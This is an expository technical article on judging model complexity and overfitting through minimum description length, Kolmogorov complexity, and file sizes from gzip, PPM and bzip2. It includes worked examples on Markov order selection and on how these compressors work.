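# Detecting overfitting with compressors: minimum description length and gzip or PPM file sizes as estimates of model complexity

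## Overfitting, Kolmogorov complexity and description length

A machine-learning model overfits when it fits chance features of its training data, such as measurement errors, and so predicts new data worse than a simpler model would. The usual check is to test the model on held-out data. Some researchers have tried a check that needs no held-out data. They write the trained model, its outputs or its mistakes to a file, compress the file with a general-purpose program, and use the compressed size as an estimate of the model's complexity. Typical programs are gzip and PPM (prediction by partial matching), a family of compressors that predict each character from the few before it.

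Using compressors to detect overfitting draws on two connected theories. Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, is the principle of choosing the model with the smallest description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the data given that model.

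### Training error, test error and model order

Nannen (2010), in *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length*, fits polynomials of degree 0 to 60 to 300 training points and measures the average squared error of each polynomial on 3,000 test points. The two sets are a random split of 3,300 points along a smooth, wavy curve that is not a polynomial, each point shifted up or down by random noise of variance 1.

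Training error, the error on the 300 points used for fitting, can only fall or stay level as the degree rises, because every polynomial of degree 5 is also a polynomial of degree 6 with a leading coefficient of zero. At degree 299 the polynomial could pass through every training point exactly. Test error is 18 at degree 0, where the model is a flat line at the average height, and declines slowly to 2.7 at degree 43. From degree 44 on it rises sharply and soon far exceeds the flat line's error, although the fit to the training points keeps improving. The low-degree polynomials underfit because they are too simple to follow the curve, so their error is large on both training and test points. The polynomials well beyond degree 43 overfit because they follow the noise in the 300 training points.

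The degree here is the model order, the setting that limits how complex a model can be. In a decision tree, the corresponding setting is the size of the tree. In a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the k symbols before it, the order is k. For a string of 0s and 1s, there are 2^k possible contexts of length k, and the model holds one probability for each, the frequency with which a 1 followed that context in the training string. Order 10 means 1,024 probabilities. If the training string is 1,000 coin tosses, most of the contexts that appear do so only once or twice. A context that appears once gets a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the model makes a certain prediction from a single observation. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) describes the extreme case. For a sample of n symbols, a chain of order n − 1 whose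 starting state is the first n − 1 symbols gives the whole sample a probability of 1, but it is useless for predicting any other string.

As a model gains parameters, its test error can fall, rise, and then fall again, a pattern called "double descent". *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) shows this by fitting polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to about 20 points. Test error peaks near degree 20, where the polynomial has just enough coefficients to pass through all the points, and falls again beyond degree 30. Large neural networks often show the same pattern, as does a linear model in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the second descent appears when one measures complexity by the number of parameters, which may be a poor measure. A 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which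 Freeborn (2026) recounts in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, is good evidence that it is. Neural networks fitted randomly assigned labels perfectly, while the same architectures generalized well from real labels. The parameter count was the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish memorizing from learning. A measure of what the trained model contains might do better, and Kolmogorov complexity is a natural candidate.

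### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A loop that prints it takes a little over forty characters, or about 350 bits, so its K is much smaller than its length. Another comes from tossing a fair coin 10,000 times. The shortest program for it almost certainly consists of a print command followed by the whole string, so its K is about 10,000.

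A counting argument shows why coin tosses almost never have a short description. There are 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits, but fewer than 2^9,980 descriptions of at most 9,979 bits. So fewer than one string in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself, whatever the method of description. Compression is informative because so few strings compress well.

The value of K for a string x depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. The shortest Java program that prints x can be run in LISP by writing a Java compiler in LISP and feeding it that program. K measured in LISP therefore exceeds K measured in Java by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x, and the same argument works in the other direction. The constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can dominate K for a short one. For this reason, Grünwald and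 Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, treat the theory as one about strings of growing length and regard the value of K for a single string as not very meaningful.

No algorithm computes K. Shalizi (2015), in a notebook page also titled *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a short proof, credited to Nohre:

- Suppose a program P existed that returned K(x) for any string x.
- Write a program V that goes through all strings in order of length, uses P to find the K of each, and prints the first string whose K is larger than the length of V. (V has to contain its own length as a number, which takes only a few digits.)
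- Such a string exists, because there are only finitely many programs as short as V and infinitely many strings.
- But V has just printed that string, so the string's K is at most the length of V. This is a contradiction, and P cannot exist.

One can still approximate K from above by running more and more candidate programs for longer and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far. The estimates eventually reach K, but the search does not show when this has happened.

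### Codes and probabilities

Compression and prediction are connected because the length of a code word corresponds to a probability. Suppose a sender and a receiver agree to write a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. No word is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one ends. This rule limits the number of short words. Giving 0 to a uses up all words that start with 0, which is half of all possible words. In general, a word of length L uses up a share 2^−L of the possible words, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. The probabilities of different outcomes also cannot add up to more than 1. A word of length L therefore corresponds to a probability of 2^−L, and an outcome of probability p needs about −log2 p bits.

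Better predictions mean shorter codes. If a model gave a probability of 0.9 to the outcome that occurred, encoding that outcome takes 0.15 bits. At 0.5 it takes one bit, and at 0.01 it takes 6.6 bits. The cross-entropy loss that engineers minimize when they train a classifier or a language model is the same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm. The total training loss is therefore, in effect, the compressed size of the training labels for someone who has the model.

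The entropy of a random source is the average number of bits per outcome under the best possible code, H = −Σ p log2 p. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. If a coin lands 1 a fifth of the time, the best code uses 2.32 bits for a 1 and 0.32 for a 0, an average of 0.72 bits per toss. Ten thousand tosses of this coin therefore fit into about 7,200 bits. Encoding them with the wrong model, as if the coin were fair, would take 10,000 bits, or 2,800 more.

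For a simple source, the average K of its strings is close to the source's entropy. Grünwald and Vitányi state that the average K of strings from a source P is at least H(P) and at most H(P) + K(P) plus a constant, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The lower bound holds because shortest programs are themselves a code, and no code beats the entropy on average. The upper bound holds because a program that decodes the source's best code can print x when given the code word for x. For n tosses of a coin with a simple bias, K(P) grows only with the logarithm of n while the entropy grows with n, so the gap per toss approaches zero. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that the gap need not be small for a complicated source. The theorem also covers only the average, so the K of a single string can be far below its code length.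 For example, a fair coin could produce a run of 10,000 zeros, which would take 10,000 bits in the coin's code but has a tiny K.

### Why memorizing saves nothing

We can compare descriptions of the string of 10,000 lopsided tosses, used as training data, by adding the bits for the model to the bits for the data. Listing the string outright takes 10,000 bits. A biased-coin model takes 14 bits to state the number of 1s and about 7,200 more to encode the tosses, which saves more than a quarter. Grünwald's chain of order n − 1 gives the string a probability of 1, so encoding the data with it takes no bits. But the chain is a lookup table, and stating it requires writing out the string, so the total is again 10,000 bits.

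Ordinary overfitting lies between these cases. A Markov model of order 10 needs 1,024 probabilities, which take 7,168 bits at 7 bits each. To match the total description length of the biased coin model, it would have to encode all 10,000 tosses in about 60 bits, which is impossible because the tosses are independent. The Markov model does reach a lower training loss, but its parameters take many times more bits than it saves on the data. A polynomial of degree 299 through 300 noisy points has a similar problem, since it replaces 300 heights with 300 coefficients.

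Freeborn turns this into a definition, under which a hypothesis compresses the data only if its own length plus the length of the data given the hypothesis is less than the length of the data listed outright. Memorization is then the limiting case of zero compression, in which the model's description grows with the size of the dataset instead of with the complexity of the underlying pattern. Freeborn adds that compression alone is not enough. An image classifier that relies on the background of its training photographs may compress their labels very well and still fail on photographs taken elsewhere.

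Description length is a valid measure of complexity only if one designs the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, as Grünwald points out, one can always design a code in which the single digit 1 stands for the observed string, so that any dataset "compresses" to one bit. The information has moved into the code book, whose length is not counted. Neural networks can hide information in a similar way. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a network that could, in principle, store an entire body of text in the digits of one weight. Counting bits instead of nonzero weights would reveal the stored text.

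In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any bits the model saves in encoding them must come from memorization. The amount memorized rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters. Storing the weights in 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the file size but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the bits in a raw weight file are therefore not memorized data, and the file's size is a poor measure of memorization unless the excess is removed first. On real text, the models memorized up to their capacity. Once the data exceeded it, they memorized less of particular passages and relied more on general patterns.

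### Compressed size as a stand-in

K is uncomputable, so practitioners use C(x), the size of x after compression with a named lossless compressor. Up to a constant, C(x) is an upper bound on K(x), because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints x. Shalizi warns that no algorithm approximates K, and names gzip specifically. Grünwald and Vitányi claim only that, for many compressors, C(x) is close to K(x) for most strings in the set of interest. Both can be right, because C(x) is close to K(x) for some strings and not others. For fair or biased coin tosses, a decent compressor gets close to the entropy, and K is close to it too. A very short program prints the digits of π, but gzip will not find it. Whether the method works on a trained model depends on which of these cases the model's file resembles, and nobody can tell that from the file size.

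Even for ordinary text, compressed size depends greatly on the compressor. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, report that gzip shrinks one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best program on the same benchmark reaches about 97, including the size of each program. Using the gzip figure as the text's information content would overestimate it by a factor of more than three.

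Even a perfect measure of compression might not track how well a model predicts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, still treat it as an open question which notion of compression, if any, explains why large neural networks predict well on new data. The lookup-table argument gives a reason to expect that a model that has memorized its sample will produce a larger file than one that has learned the pattern, but it does not establish when a compressor like gzip, applied to a particular file in a particular format, will show the difference.

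## Computing a description length when the model's form is known

For some models one can calculate the description length directly, without a compressor. The simplest case is a Markov model of order k, which consists of 2^k probabilities, each of which takes a known number of bits to encode. The calculation provides a check on gzip and PPM, because when it clearly indicates one model order, a compressed size that tracks complexity should indicate the same order.

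### The price of a parameter

The oldest form of MDL uses a two-part code, which encodes a model M and then the data D given M, in a total of L(M) + L(D|M) bits. L(D|M) is −log2 P(D|M), and L(M) depends on the number of digits used for each parameter.

When a coin that lands 1 with probability p is tossed n times, the frequency of 1s typically differs from p by about √(p(1−p)/n), so digits much finer than 1/√n reflect chance variation in the sample. The interval from 0 to 1 contains √n steps of width 1/√n, and specifying one takes log2 √n = ½ log2 n bits. For 1,000 tosses, that is about 32 steps and 4.98 bits.

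A grid coarser or finer than 32 steps gives a longer total description. Rounding p by an amount δ lengthens the code for the data by about nδ²/(2p(1−p) ln 2) bits. For 1,000 tosses and p = 0.3, a grid of 32 steps has a rounding error of at most 1/64, which adds at most 0.84 bits. A grid of 8 steps would shorten the code for the parameter by two bits but could lengthen the code for the data by 13. A grid of 1,024 steps would lengthen the code for the parameter by five bits and shorten the code for the data by less than one.

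The number of extra bits needed for an unknown probability does not depend on the rounding trick. The earlier string of 10,000 lopsided tosses had exactly 2,000 1s. Stating that number takes 13.3 bits, and giving the string's position in the list of all strings of that length with 2,000 1s, as Grünwald (2007) does in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, takes 7,212.6. The total is 6.6 bits more than the 7,219.3 bits the string would take under the right probability, and ½ log2 10,000 is also 6.6. The earlier example of an order-10 Markov model rounded this up to 7 bits per probability.

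### A source with a memory of three bits

Suppose each bit from a binary source differs from the bit three places earlier with probability 0.7, so the source's true order, k*, is 3. A learner sees n = 1,000 bits and has to choose an order from 0 to 6. *Learning, Complexity and Information Density* (Ratsaby, 2009) used sources of this kind to test compressed size as a measure of a learner's complexity.

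The source interleaves three independent sequences. Bits 1, 4, 7 and so on form the first, bits 2, 5, 8 and so on the second, and bits 3, 6, 9 and so on the third. A model that predicts from only the last one or two bits uses none from the next bit's sequence, so the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and takes 1 bit to encode. A model that predicts from the last three bits can use the previous bit of the same sequence, which reduces the average code length to −0.3 log2 0.3 − 0.7 log2 0.7 = 0.881 bits. Using more than three bits does not reduce it further.

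These costs assume the true probabilities, but the learner uses the frequencies in its own sample, which fit that sample slightly better. The rounding formula gives the size of the gain. An estimated probability misses the true one by δ, and the average of δ² is p(1−p)/n. Putting this into nδ²/(2p(1−p) ln 2) leaves 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits per parameter. Each parameter therefore costs 4.98 bits to state and returns 0.72, a net price of 4.26. (Below order 3 the gain is slightly smaller, because the bits are not independent tosses, but the difference is under half a bit in total.)

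| Order k | Parameters | Data, true probabilities (bits) | Net price of parameters (bits) | Expected total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 1,004.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 8.5 | 1,008.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 17.0 | 1,017.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 881.3 | 34.1 | 915.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 881.3 | 68.2 | 949.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 881.3 | 136.4 | 1,017.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 881.3 | 272.7 | 1,154.0 |

From order 0 to order 2 the total rises slightly, because the added parameters capture no structure in the data. At order 3 the data take 119 fewer bits to encode and the parameters only 17 more, so the total drops by about 102 bits. Beyond order 3 the bits needed for the parameters double with every step and the added parameters only fit noise more closely, so the total rises by 34 bits, then 68, then 136. Choosing by training loss alone would select order 6, whose fitted probabilities encode the sample in about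 835 bits, against 876 at order 3.

Writing out the raw string takes 1,000 bits, and only the models of order 3 and 4 take fewer. A model of order 5 can express the true pattern exactly, but with 1,000 bits of data it takes more space than the raw string.

The table gives averages. The length of the encoded data at order 3 varies by about 18 bits either way from sample to sample, but the lengths at orders 4, 5 and 6 rise and fall almost identically with it, so the differences between orders vary much less than the totals. For order 4 to give a shorter total than order 3, its eight extra parameters would have to shorten the encoded data by at least 40 bits by chance. They shorten it by about 6 bits on average, and the chance of 40 or more is a few in a billion.

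With fewer than about 180 bits of data, the saving of 0.119 bits per symbol no longer offsets the bits needed to encode seven extra parameters, so order 0 has the smallest expected total even though the source has order 3. Grünwald defends this behaviour on the grounds that simple models tend to predict better from small samples, without claiming that they are more often true.

A description length also depends on the set of candidate models and how they are written down. The source here has only one unknown number, the probability of 0.7. A model of the form "opposite of the bit three places back, with probability p" would need about 885.5 bits, plus a few to say how far back to look. An order-3 Markov model has to encode eight probabilities because its form does not allow the simpler description, which needs only five bits for the probability.

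### Normalized maximum likelihood

The grid of √n steps is a sensible code for a parameter, but the same model can have a short description under one code and a long one under another. Grünwald calls two-part MDL "crude" when one chooses the model's code by intuition, and warns that the procedure then risks becoming arbitrary. *Minimum description length revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2020) sets out the modern form, which avoids coding the parameters separately. It assigns a single probability distribution to each family of models, such as all coins of any bias, and selects the family whose distribution gives the data the shortest code.

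Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) is the main way to construct that distribution. It first gives every possible dataset the highest probability that any member of the family assigns to it. For two tosses of a coin, 00 gets 1, from the coin that always lands 0, and 11 gets 1, from the coin that always lands 1. The strings 01 and 10 get ¼ each, from a fair coin. These four numbers add up to 2.5, so they don't form a probability distribution and no code corresponds to them. NML then divides each by 2.5, which gives 0.4 each for 00 and 11 and 0.1 each for 01 and 10, and these add up to 1.

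The division adds the same log2 2.5 = 1.32 bits to the code length of every dataset. These extra bits are the complexity of the family. They measure how many different datasets the family can fit well, and computing them doesn't require choosing a grid. For 1,000 tosses the sum is about 40 and the complexity about 5.3 bits, a third of a bit more than ½ log2 n. A family that contains a perfect predictor for every string of n bits, like the lookup table, has a sum of 2^n and a complexity of n bits, so its code for any string is as long as the string itself.

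Grünwald and Roos justify the NML distribution by comparing the probability it gives a dataset with the probability from the best-fitting member of the family, chosen with hindsight. NML makes the worst-case ratio of the first to the second as high as possible, without assuming that any member of the family is true. They also show that for well-behaved families with k parameters, the code length is the best fit's code length plus (k/2) log n plus a constant. The same expansion holds for well-designed two-part codes, for Bayesian codes and, on average, for prequential codes, which predict the data in sequence. The penalty in the table therefore does not depend on which of these codes is used, at least when n is large compared with the number of parameters.

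The constant can matter, because families with equally many parameters may differ in how much they can fit. Grünwald gives an example from psychophysics, in which two models relate the strength of a stimulus x to its perceived strength y. Stevens's model is y = ax^b plus noise, and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b) plus noise. Both have two parameters, so counting parameters would treat them as equally complex. But Stevens's model can fit many more patterns of data, so it has a larger complexity term and a greater risk of overfitting.

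For many common families, including normal distributions with an unknown mean, the sum in NML is infinite. One then has to weight the parameter values with what Grünwald and Roos call a luckiness function, which favours some values over others. NML therefore still involves a choice in these cases, but the effect of that choice on the code length of any dataset is now explicit.

For Markov models of high order, ½ log2 n bits per parameter is also too many. A context of k bits occurs only about n/2^k times in n observations, so its probability needs only about ½ log2(n/2^k) bits. Csiszár and Shields (1999), in *Consistency of the BIC order estimator*, prove a bound of this kind for a Bayesian code that treats each context as a separate coin. At order 6 in the example, a context appears about 16 times, and stating its probability takes about 2 bits instead of 5. Under this code the expected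 totals for orders 0 to 6 are about 1,005, 1,008, 1,014, 906, 923, 948 and 983 bits. The minimum stays at order 3, but the increase from order 3 to order 6 falls from 239 bits to 77. File sizes from a compressor that tracks description length well could therefore rise much more gently on the overfitting side than the table suggests.

### Handwriting and a robot arm

*Applying MDL to learn best model granularity* (Gao, Li and Vitanyi, 2000) tests whether the setting with the smallest description length also predicts best on new data. The first task was to recognize characters handwritten by one person, who drew each of 62 letters and digits three times on a digitizing tablet. The program reduced each drawing to points spaced at a fixed interval along the pen's path, merged similar drawings into prototypes, and assigned a new drawing to the nearest prototype. The setting to choose was the interval,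 since points spaced too closely record accidental details of a particular drawing and points spaced too widely lose its shape.

Gao and colleagues measured the size of the model as twice the number of points in all prototypes, because the program stored prototypes as real numbers, which take twice the memory of the integers in the drawings. They measured the errors as the total number of points in the training drawings that the program got wrong. The sum of the two was smallest at an interval of 8, where the program recognized 98.2% of the training drawings. The same person then drew the 62 characters again as a test, and the program recognized all of them at intervals of 5, 6 and 7.

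The second task was to learn how the two joint angles of a simulated robot arm determine the position of its hand. The model was a neural network with a single hidden layer of between 2 and 15 nodes, trained on 100 noisy examples from two limited ranges of angles and tested on a wider range. Gao and colleagues assigned 16 bits to each weight, and each hidden node has four weights, so each node added 64 bits to the description length. Each training example whose error exceeded a fixed cutoff added 32 bits. The total was smallest at 7 hidden nodes. In a separate comparison over 30 random training sets, the average test error was lowest at 8.

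In both tasks, the model MDL selects is one step simpler than the experimental best, although Gao and colleagues write that the two coincide. This is close enough to be encouraging, given that the calculation used only training data, but the evidence is weak. With 62 test characters, one mistake changes the score by 1.6 percentage points, so the handwriting test can hardly separate an interval of 7 from one of 8.

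The robot arm example also shows how much the result can depend on the code. At 16 bits per weight, an extra node adds 64 bits, so it shortens the total description only if it brings more than two examples under the cutoff. At 8 bits per weight, more than one would be enough, and the preferred network might have been larger. For 100 examples, the ½ log2 n rule would assign 3.3 bits per weight, about a fifth of what Gao and colleagues used. They had practical reasons for choosing 16 bits, but MDL did not determine that number. Shalizi raises this objection in another notebook page, *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*. He questions how the code for models is chosen, and doubts that MDL in practice does much better than other complexity penalties, or sometimes even than fitting with no penalty.

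### When more data do not help

It is partly true for Markov models that a poor code matters less as data accumulate. The table's penalty of ½ log2 n per parameter is the one used in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), an approximation to MDL. *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator* (Csiszár and Shields, 2000) proves that BIC eventually settles on the true order of a Markov chain, even when the candidate orders have no upper limit. It also proves that the more exact Bayesian code, which BIC approximates, can fail without such a limit. For tosses of a fair coin, whose true order is 0, the order this code chooses grows without bound as the tosses accumulate. NML has the same defect.

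An example with 1,000 fair coin tosses and a model of order 30 shows the cause. There are about a billion contexts of 30 bits, so almost certainly none occurs twice in the sample. In a new context the Bayesian code predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability, so each toss takes 1 bit and the whole string takes 1,000. Order 0 takes about 1,005 bits because it encodes one unnecessary parameter. BIC would penalize order 30 for a billion parameters and so would never select it. A code must also name the order, which typically takes about 2 log2 k bits, or 10 bits for order 30. These extra bits are enough to make order 0 the shorter description for 1,000 tosses, but its parameter takes about ½ log2 n bits, which eventually exceeds them as n grows.

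Csiszár and Shields cite an earlier result by Andrew Barron that the Bayesian code finds the right order for almost all parameter values. The exceptions, which include the fair coin, form a set with zero volume. According to *Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation* (2013), consistency returns if the largest candidate order grows more slowly than log n. *On the minimal penalty for Markov order estimation* (2009) proves that if the largest candidate order grows in proportion to log n, a penalty proportional to log log n, much smaller than BIC's, is enough. Choosing order 30 for a fair coin also does little harm to prediction, because the model still gives nearly every new toss a probability of one half.

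Harm to prediction does occur when the source lies outside the set of candidate models. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a classification problem in which two-part MDL overfits however much data it receives. One version of it runs as follows:

- Labels are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one good classifier gets a random 20% of them wrong.
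- The list of candidates also contains infinitely many bad classifiers. Every bad classifier is right on easy examples, which make up 32% of the total, and guesses on the hard ones, so it is wrong 34% of the time.
- In a sample of 1,000 examples, about 680 are hard. Roughly one bad classifier in 2^680 guesses all of them correctly by luck, and because the list is infinite, such a classifier exists.
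- Naming the lucky classifier by its place in the list takes about 680 bits, plus fewer than 20 to mark where the number ends. It makes no mistakes on the sample, so the labels cost nothing more.
- The good classifier is cheap to name, but specifying which 200 of the 1,000 labels it gets wrong takes 717 bits.

MDL therefore picks the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on 34% of new examples, when the best classifier would be wrong on only 20%. Doubling the sample roughly doubles both description lengths, so the preference never reverses. Grünwald and Langford prove that the error rate MDL ends up with can be anything up to half the entropy of the best classifier's error rate. The gap is widest when the best classifier's error rate is 20%, in which case MDL's can be as high as 36%. The proof assumes a code that names the j-th classifier in not much more than log2 j bits, which is a common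 choice.

The construction works because the code treats a classifier's mistakes as noise that is equally likely on every example. In this problem, the bad classifiers' mistakes are concentrated on the hard examples, and the classifiers' combined outputs contain information about the label that no candidate model can express. The usual argument for MDL relies on a wrong model being unlikely to encode the data in many fewer bits than the true one. When the true model is not on the list, a worse model can encode the data in many fewer bits than the best one available.

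Grünwald and Langford's example is artificial, but Grünwald and Roos report similar failures in ordinary linear regression and on some real datasets. With a finite list of models, MDL eventually selects the best one, but it may select very bad ones even at fairly large sample sizes. The repair they describe is to raise each model's probability for the data to a power η, usually below 1. This shrinks the bits counted for the data by the same factor, so a complex model has to fit much better to make up for its longer description. In the example above, an η of 0.9 would reduce the good classifier's description length to about 645 bits, and MDL would select it. Ordinary MDL cannot learn η from the data, however, so a separate procedure is needed to set it.

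## How gzip, bzip2 and PPM shorten a file

A formula gives the description length of a Markov model. Most trained models have no such formula, so their description length has to be estimated with a general-purpose compressor. A compressor can only exploit patterns that its method can express, so the size of its output depends on the method as well as the file. gzip replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. PPM predicts each character from the few before it. bzip2 rearranges the file so that characters from similar contexts end up side by side.

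### gzip: copying from the last 32 KB

gzip uses the DEFLATE format, which combines two older methods. LZ77, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977, removes repeated strings, and Huffman coding then gives short codes to common symbols. Deutsch (1996), in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, describes the procedure:

- At each position, the program looks up the next three bytes in a table of earlier positions. If they have not occurred in the last 32,768 bytes (32 KB), it writes the next byte as it stands, as a "literal", and moves on by one byte.
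- If they have occurred, the program compares the earlier occurrences with the upcoming text and picks the longest match, up to 258 bytes. It then writes two numbers, the length of the match and the distance back to it.
- Before settling on a match, the program can check whether a longer one starts one byte later. If so, it writes a single literal and takes the longer match.
- Finally, it counts how often each literal, length and distance occurs in a block of output and gives the frequent ones shorter codes. The decompressor needs these code tables, so they go into the file. For short blocks, the program can use a standard code that needs no tables.

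In the string 000111000111000111000111, saved as text with one byte per character, each character after the third is the opposite of the one three places back, as in the previous section's order-3 source without its noise. The program writes the first six characters as literals because none of the three-character strings that start there has appeared before. At the seventh character it finds 000 six places back, and the match continues for 18 characters, to the end of the string. The format allows a match to be longer than the distance back to it. The decompressor copies one character at a time, so it has already produced the seventh character when it needs it for the thirteenth.

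Under the standard code, the six literals take 48 bits, the copy's length takes 8, its distance takes 6, and the markers for the start and end of the block take 10, for a total of 72 bits, or 9 bytes. *GZIP file format specification version 4.3* (Deutsch, 1996) adds a 10-byte header and an 8-byte trailer, which holds a checksum and the original length. The 24-byte string therefore becomes a 27-byte file, though some versions of gzip may produce one byte more. If the pattern continued for 240 characters, the file would grow by only one byte, because a single longer copy would cover the rest.

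The gzip command also stores the original file's name by default. The same data therefore produce a compressed file one byte longer when the original is named order_10.txt than when it is named order_9.txt, which matters when comparing small files.

On ordinary text, the code tables take up more space than the header. Brennan (2020), in *Visualizing gzip compression with Python!*, measured how much of a compressed copy of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* the decompressor has to read to recover each part of the book. The first 100 bytes took 205 compressed bytes. The compressed and original sizes were roughly equal at about 400 bytes, which took 376, and the whole book of 174,484 bytes took 61,417.

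### PPM: counting what follows each context

PPM, which John Cleary and Ian Witten published in 1984, predicts each character instead of using pointers. It estimates a probability for the next character from counts of what followed the last few characters earlier in the file. The decompressor builds the same counts as it decodes, so the compressed file does not need to contain them. The main setting is the maximum order D, the largest number of preceding characters that the program uses as context.

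Begleiter, El-Yaniv and Yona (2011), in *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models*, set out a common variant called method C. Suppose a context has occurred n times and d different characters have followed it. A character that followed it N times gets the probability N/(n + d). The remaining d/(n + d) goes to an "escape" signal, which means that the next character is new in this context and that the decompressor should drop the oldest character and try the shorter context. Begleiter and colleagues give the example of a program that has read "abracadabra" and needs the probability of d after "ra":

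- Only c has followed "ra", once, so c gets 1/2 and the escape gets 1/2.
- After "a" alone, b has occurred twice and c and d once each, so d gets 1/7.
- The probability of d is the product, 1/14. PPM can raise it slightly by leaving c out of the second step, since the escape has already ruled c out.

An arithmetic coder turns these probabilities into bits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each character, narrows it to a part proportional to the character's probability. The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, and the coder writes a binary fraction that lies inside that interval. Identifying an interval of width 2^−21 takes about 21 bits and at most 23. An arithmetic coder can use 0.32 bits for a character of probability 0.8, whereas a Huffman code must use at least one bit for every symbol.

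On the 24-character string, a PPM program with D = 3 and an alphabet of two characters ends with these counts:

| Last three characters | Times 0 came next | Times 1 came next | Probability of the usual successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 001 | 0 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 011 | 0 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 110 | 3 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 3/4 |

These are the contexts of an order-3 Markov model, and each has only one successor in the counts. The program builds up these counts gradually. The first seven characters take one bit each, because the program has too little data to predict them. The eighth and ninth take 1.3 and 2 bits, because their three-character contexts are new and the shorter ones are ambiguous. From the tenth character on, every context has occurred before. The next six characters take 1 bit each, the six after that 0.58, and the last three 0.42. The total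 is 21 bits.

### What one wrong character costs

PPM's output keeps growing slowly as this string gets longer. If the pattern continued for 240 characters, PPM would use 42 bits, twice as many as for 24 characters, while gzip's output would grow only from 72 bits to 77. Because its output grows more slowly, gzip is better for long exact repeats.

Exceptions reverse the comparison between gzip and PPM. If the 14th character changes from 0 to 1, the string becomes 000111000111010111000111, and gzip must replace its single copy with a copy of seven characters, a literal 1, and a copy of ten characters from twelve places back. This takes 93 bits instead of 72. PPM encodes the altered character in one bit and uses slightly more bits for some later characters because their contexts have changed. Its total rises by less than 5 bits.

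In the noisy order-3 source of the previous section, 30% of the bits break the pattern. The copies gzip finds are therefore short, and it has to store a length and distance for each one. PPM can use the pattern to predict bits once its counts settle near 70% and 30%.

### bzip2: sorting a block

bzip2 works on blocks of up to 900 KB. It uses the Burrows-Wheeler transform, which Michael Burrows and David Wheeler published in 1994. The transform takes every rotation of the block, meaning the block read from each possible starting point and wrapped around at the end, and sorts the rotations alphabetically. It then outputs the last character of each. This is the character that comes just before the rotation's starting point, so the sort groups characters by the text that follows them.

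For the 24-character string, the six different rotations occur four times each, and the output is 111100000000111111110000. The transform gathers the characters into four runs. It can be undone if one also stores the position of the original string in the sorted list. bzip2 next replaces each character with its place in a list of recently used characters, which turns long runs into zeros. It then shortens the runs of zeros and applies a Huffman code.

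Like PPM, bzip2 uses the link between a character and its neighbours, but it doesn't limit the length of the context. In addition to its code tables, it stores about 27 bytes of markers and checksums, so it is a poor choice for small files.

### A one-sided estimate

K(x) is at most C(x) plus a constant, the size of the decompressor. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves this for any computable compressor that never gives two strings the same output. Using several compressors improves the bound, since K(x) is at most the smallest compressed size plus a constant that covers all the decompressors and a few bits to say which one to use.

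The constant matters for small files. Even a compact DEFLATE decompressor takes a kilobyte or more, so the bound for the 24-character string is far above the string's length. Compression can still be evidence of structure, because the counting argument from the first section applies to any compressor chosen in advance, whatever the size of its decompressor. But the structure can be trivial. For example, coin tosses saved as text shrink to a fraction of their size because the file uses only two of the 256 possible byte values.

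No compressor provides a lower bound on K. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that exhibiting a program establishes an upper bound, but that one cannot in general certify that no shorter program exists. The proof that K is uncomputable also rules out any program that returns lower bounds on K that grow without limit. If one existed, a short program could use it to find and print a string whose K exceeded the short program's length, which is a contradiction.

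*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) shows that however many steps one allows the search through candidate programs, the search overestimates K by more than any given margin for infinitely many strings.

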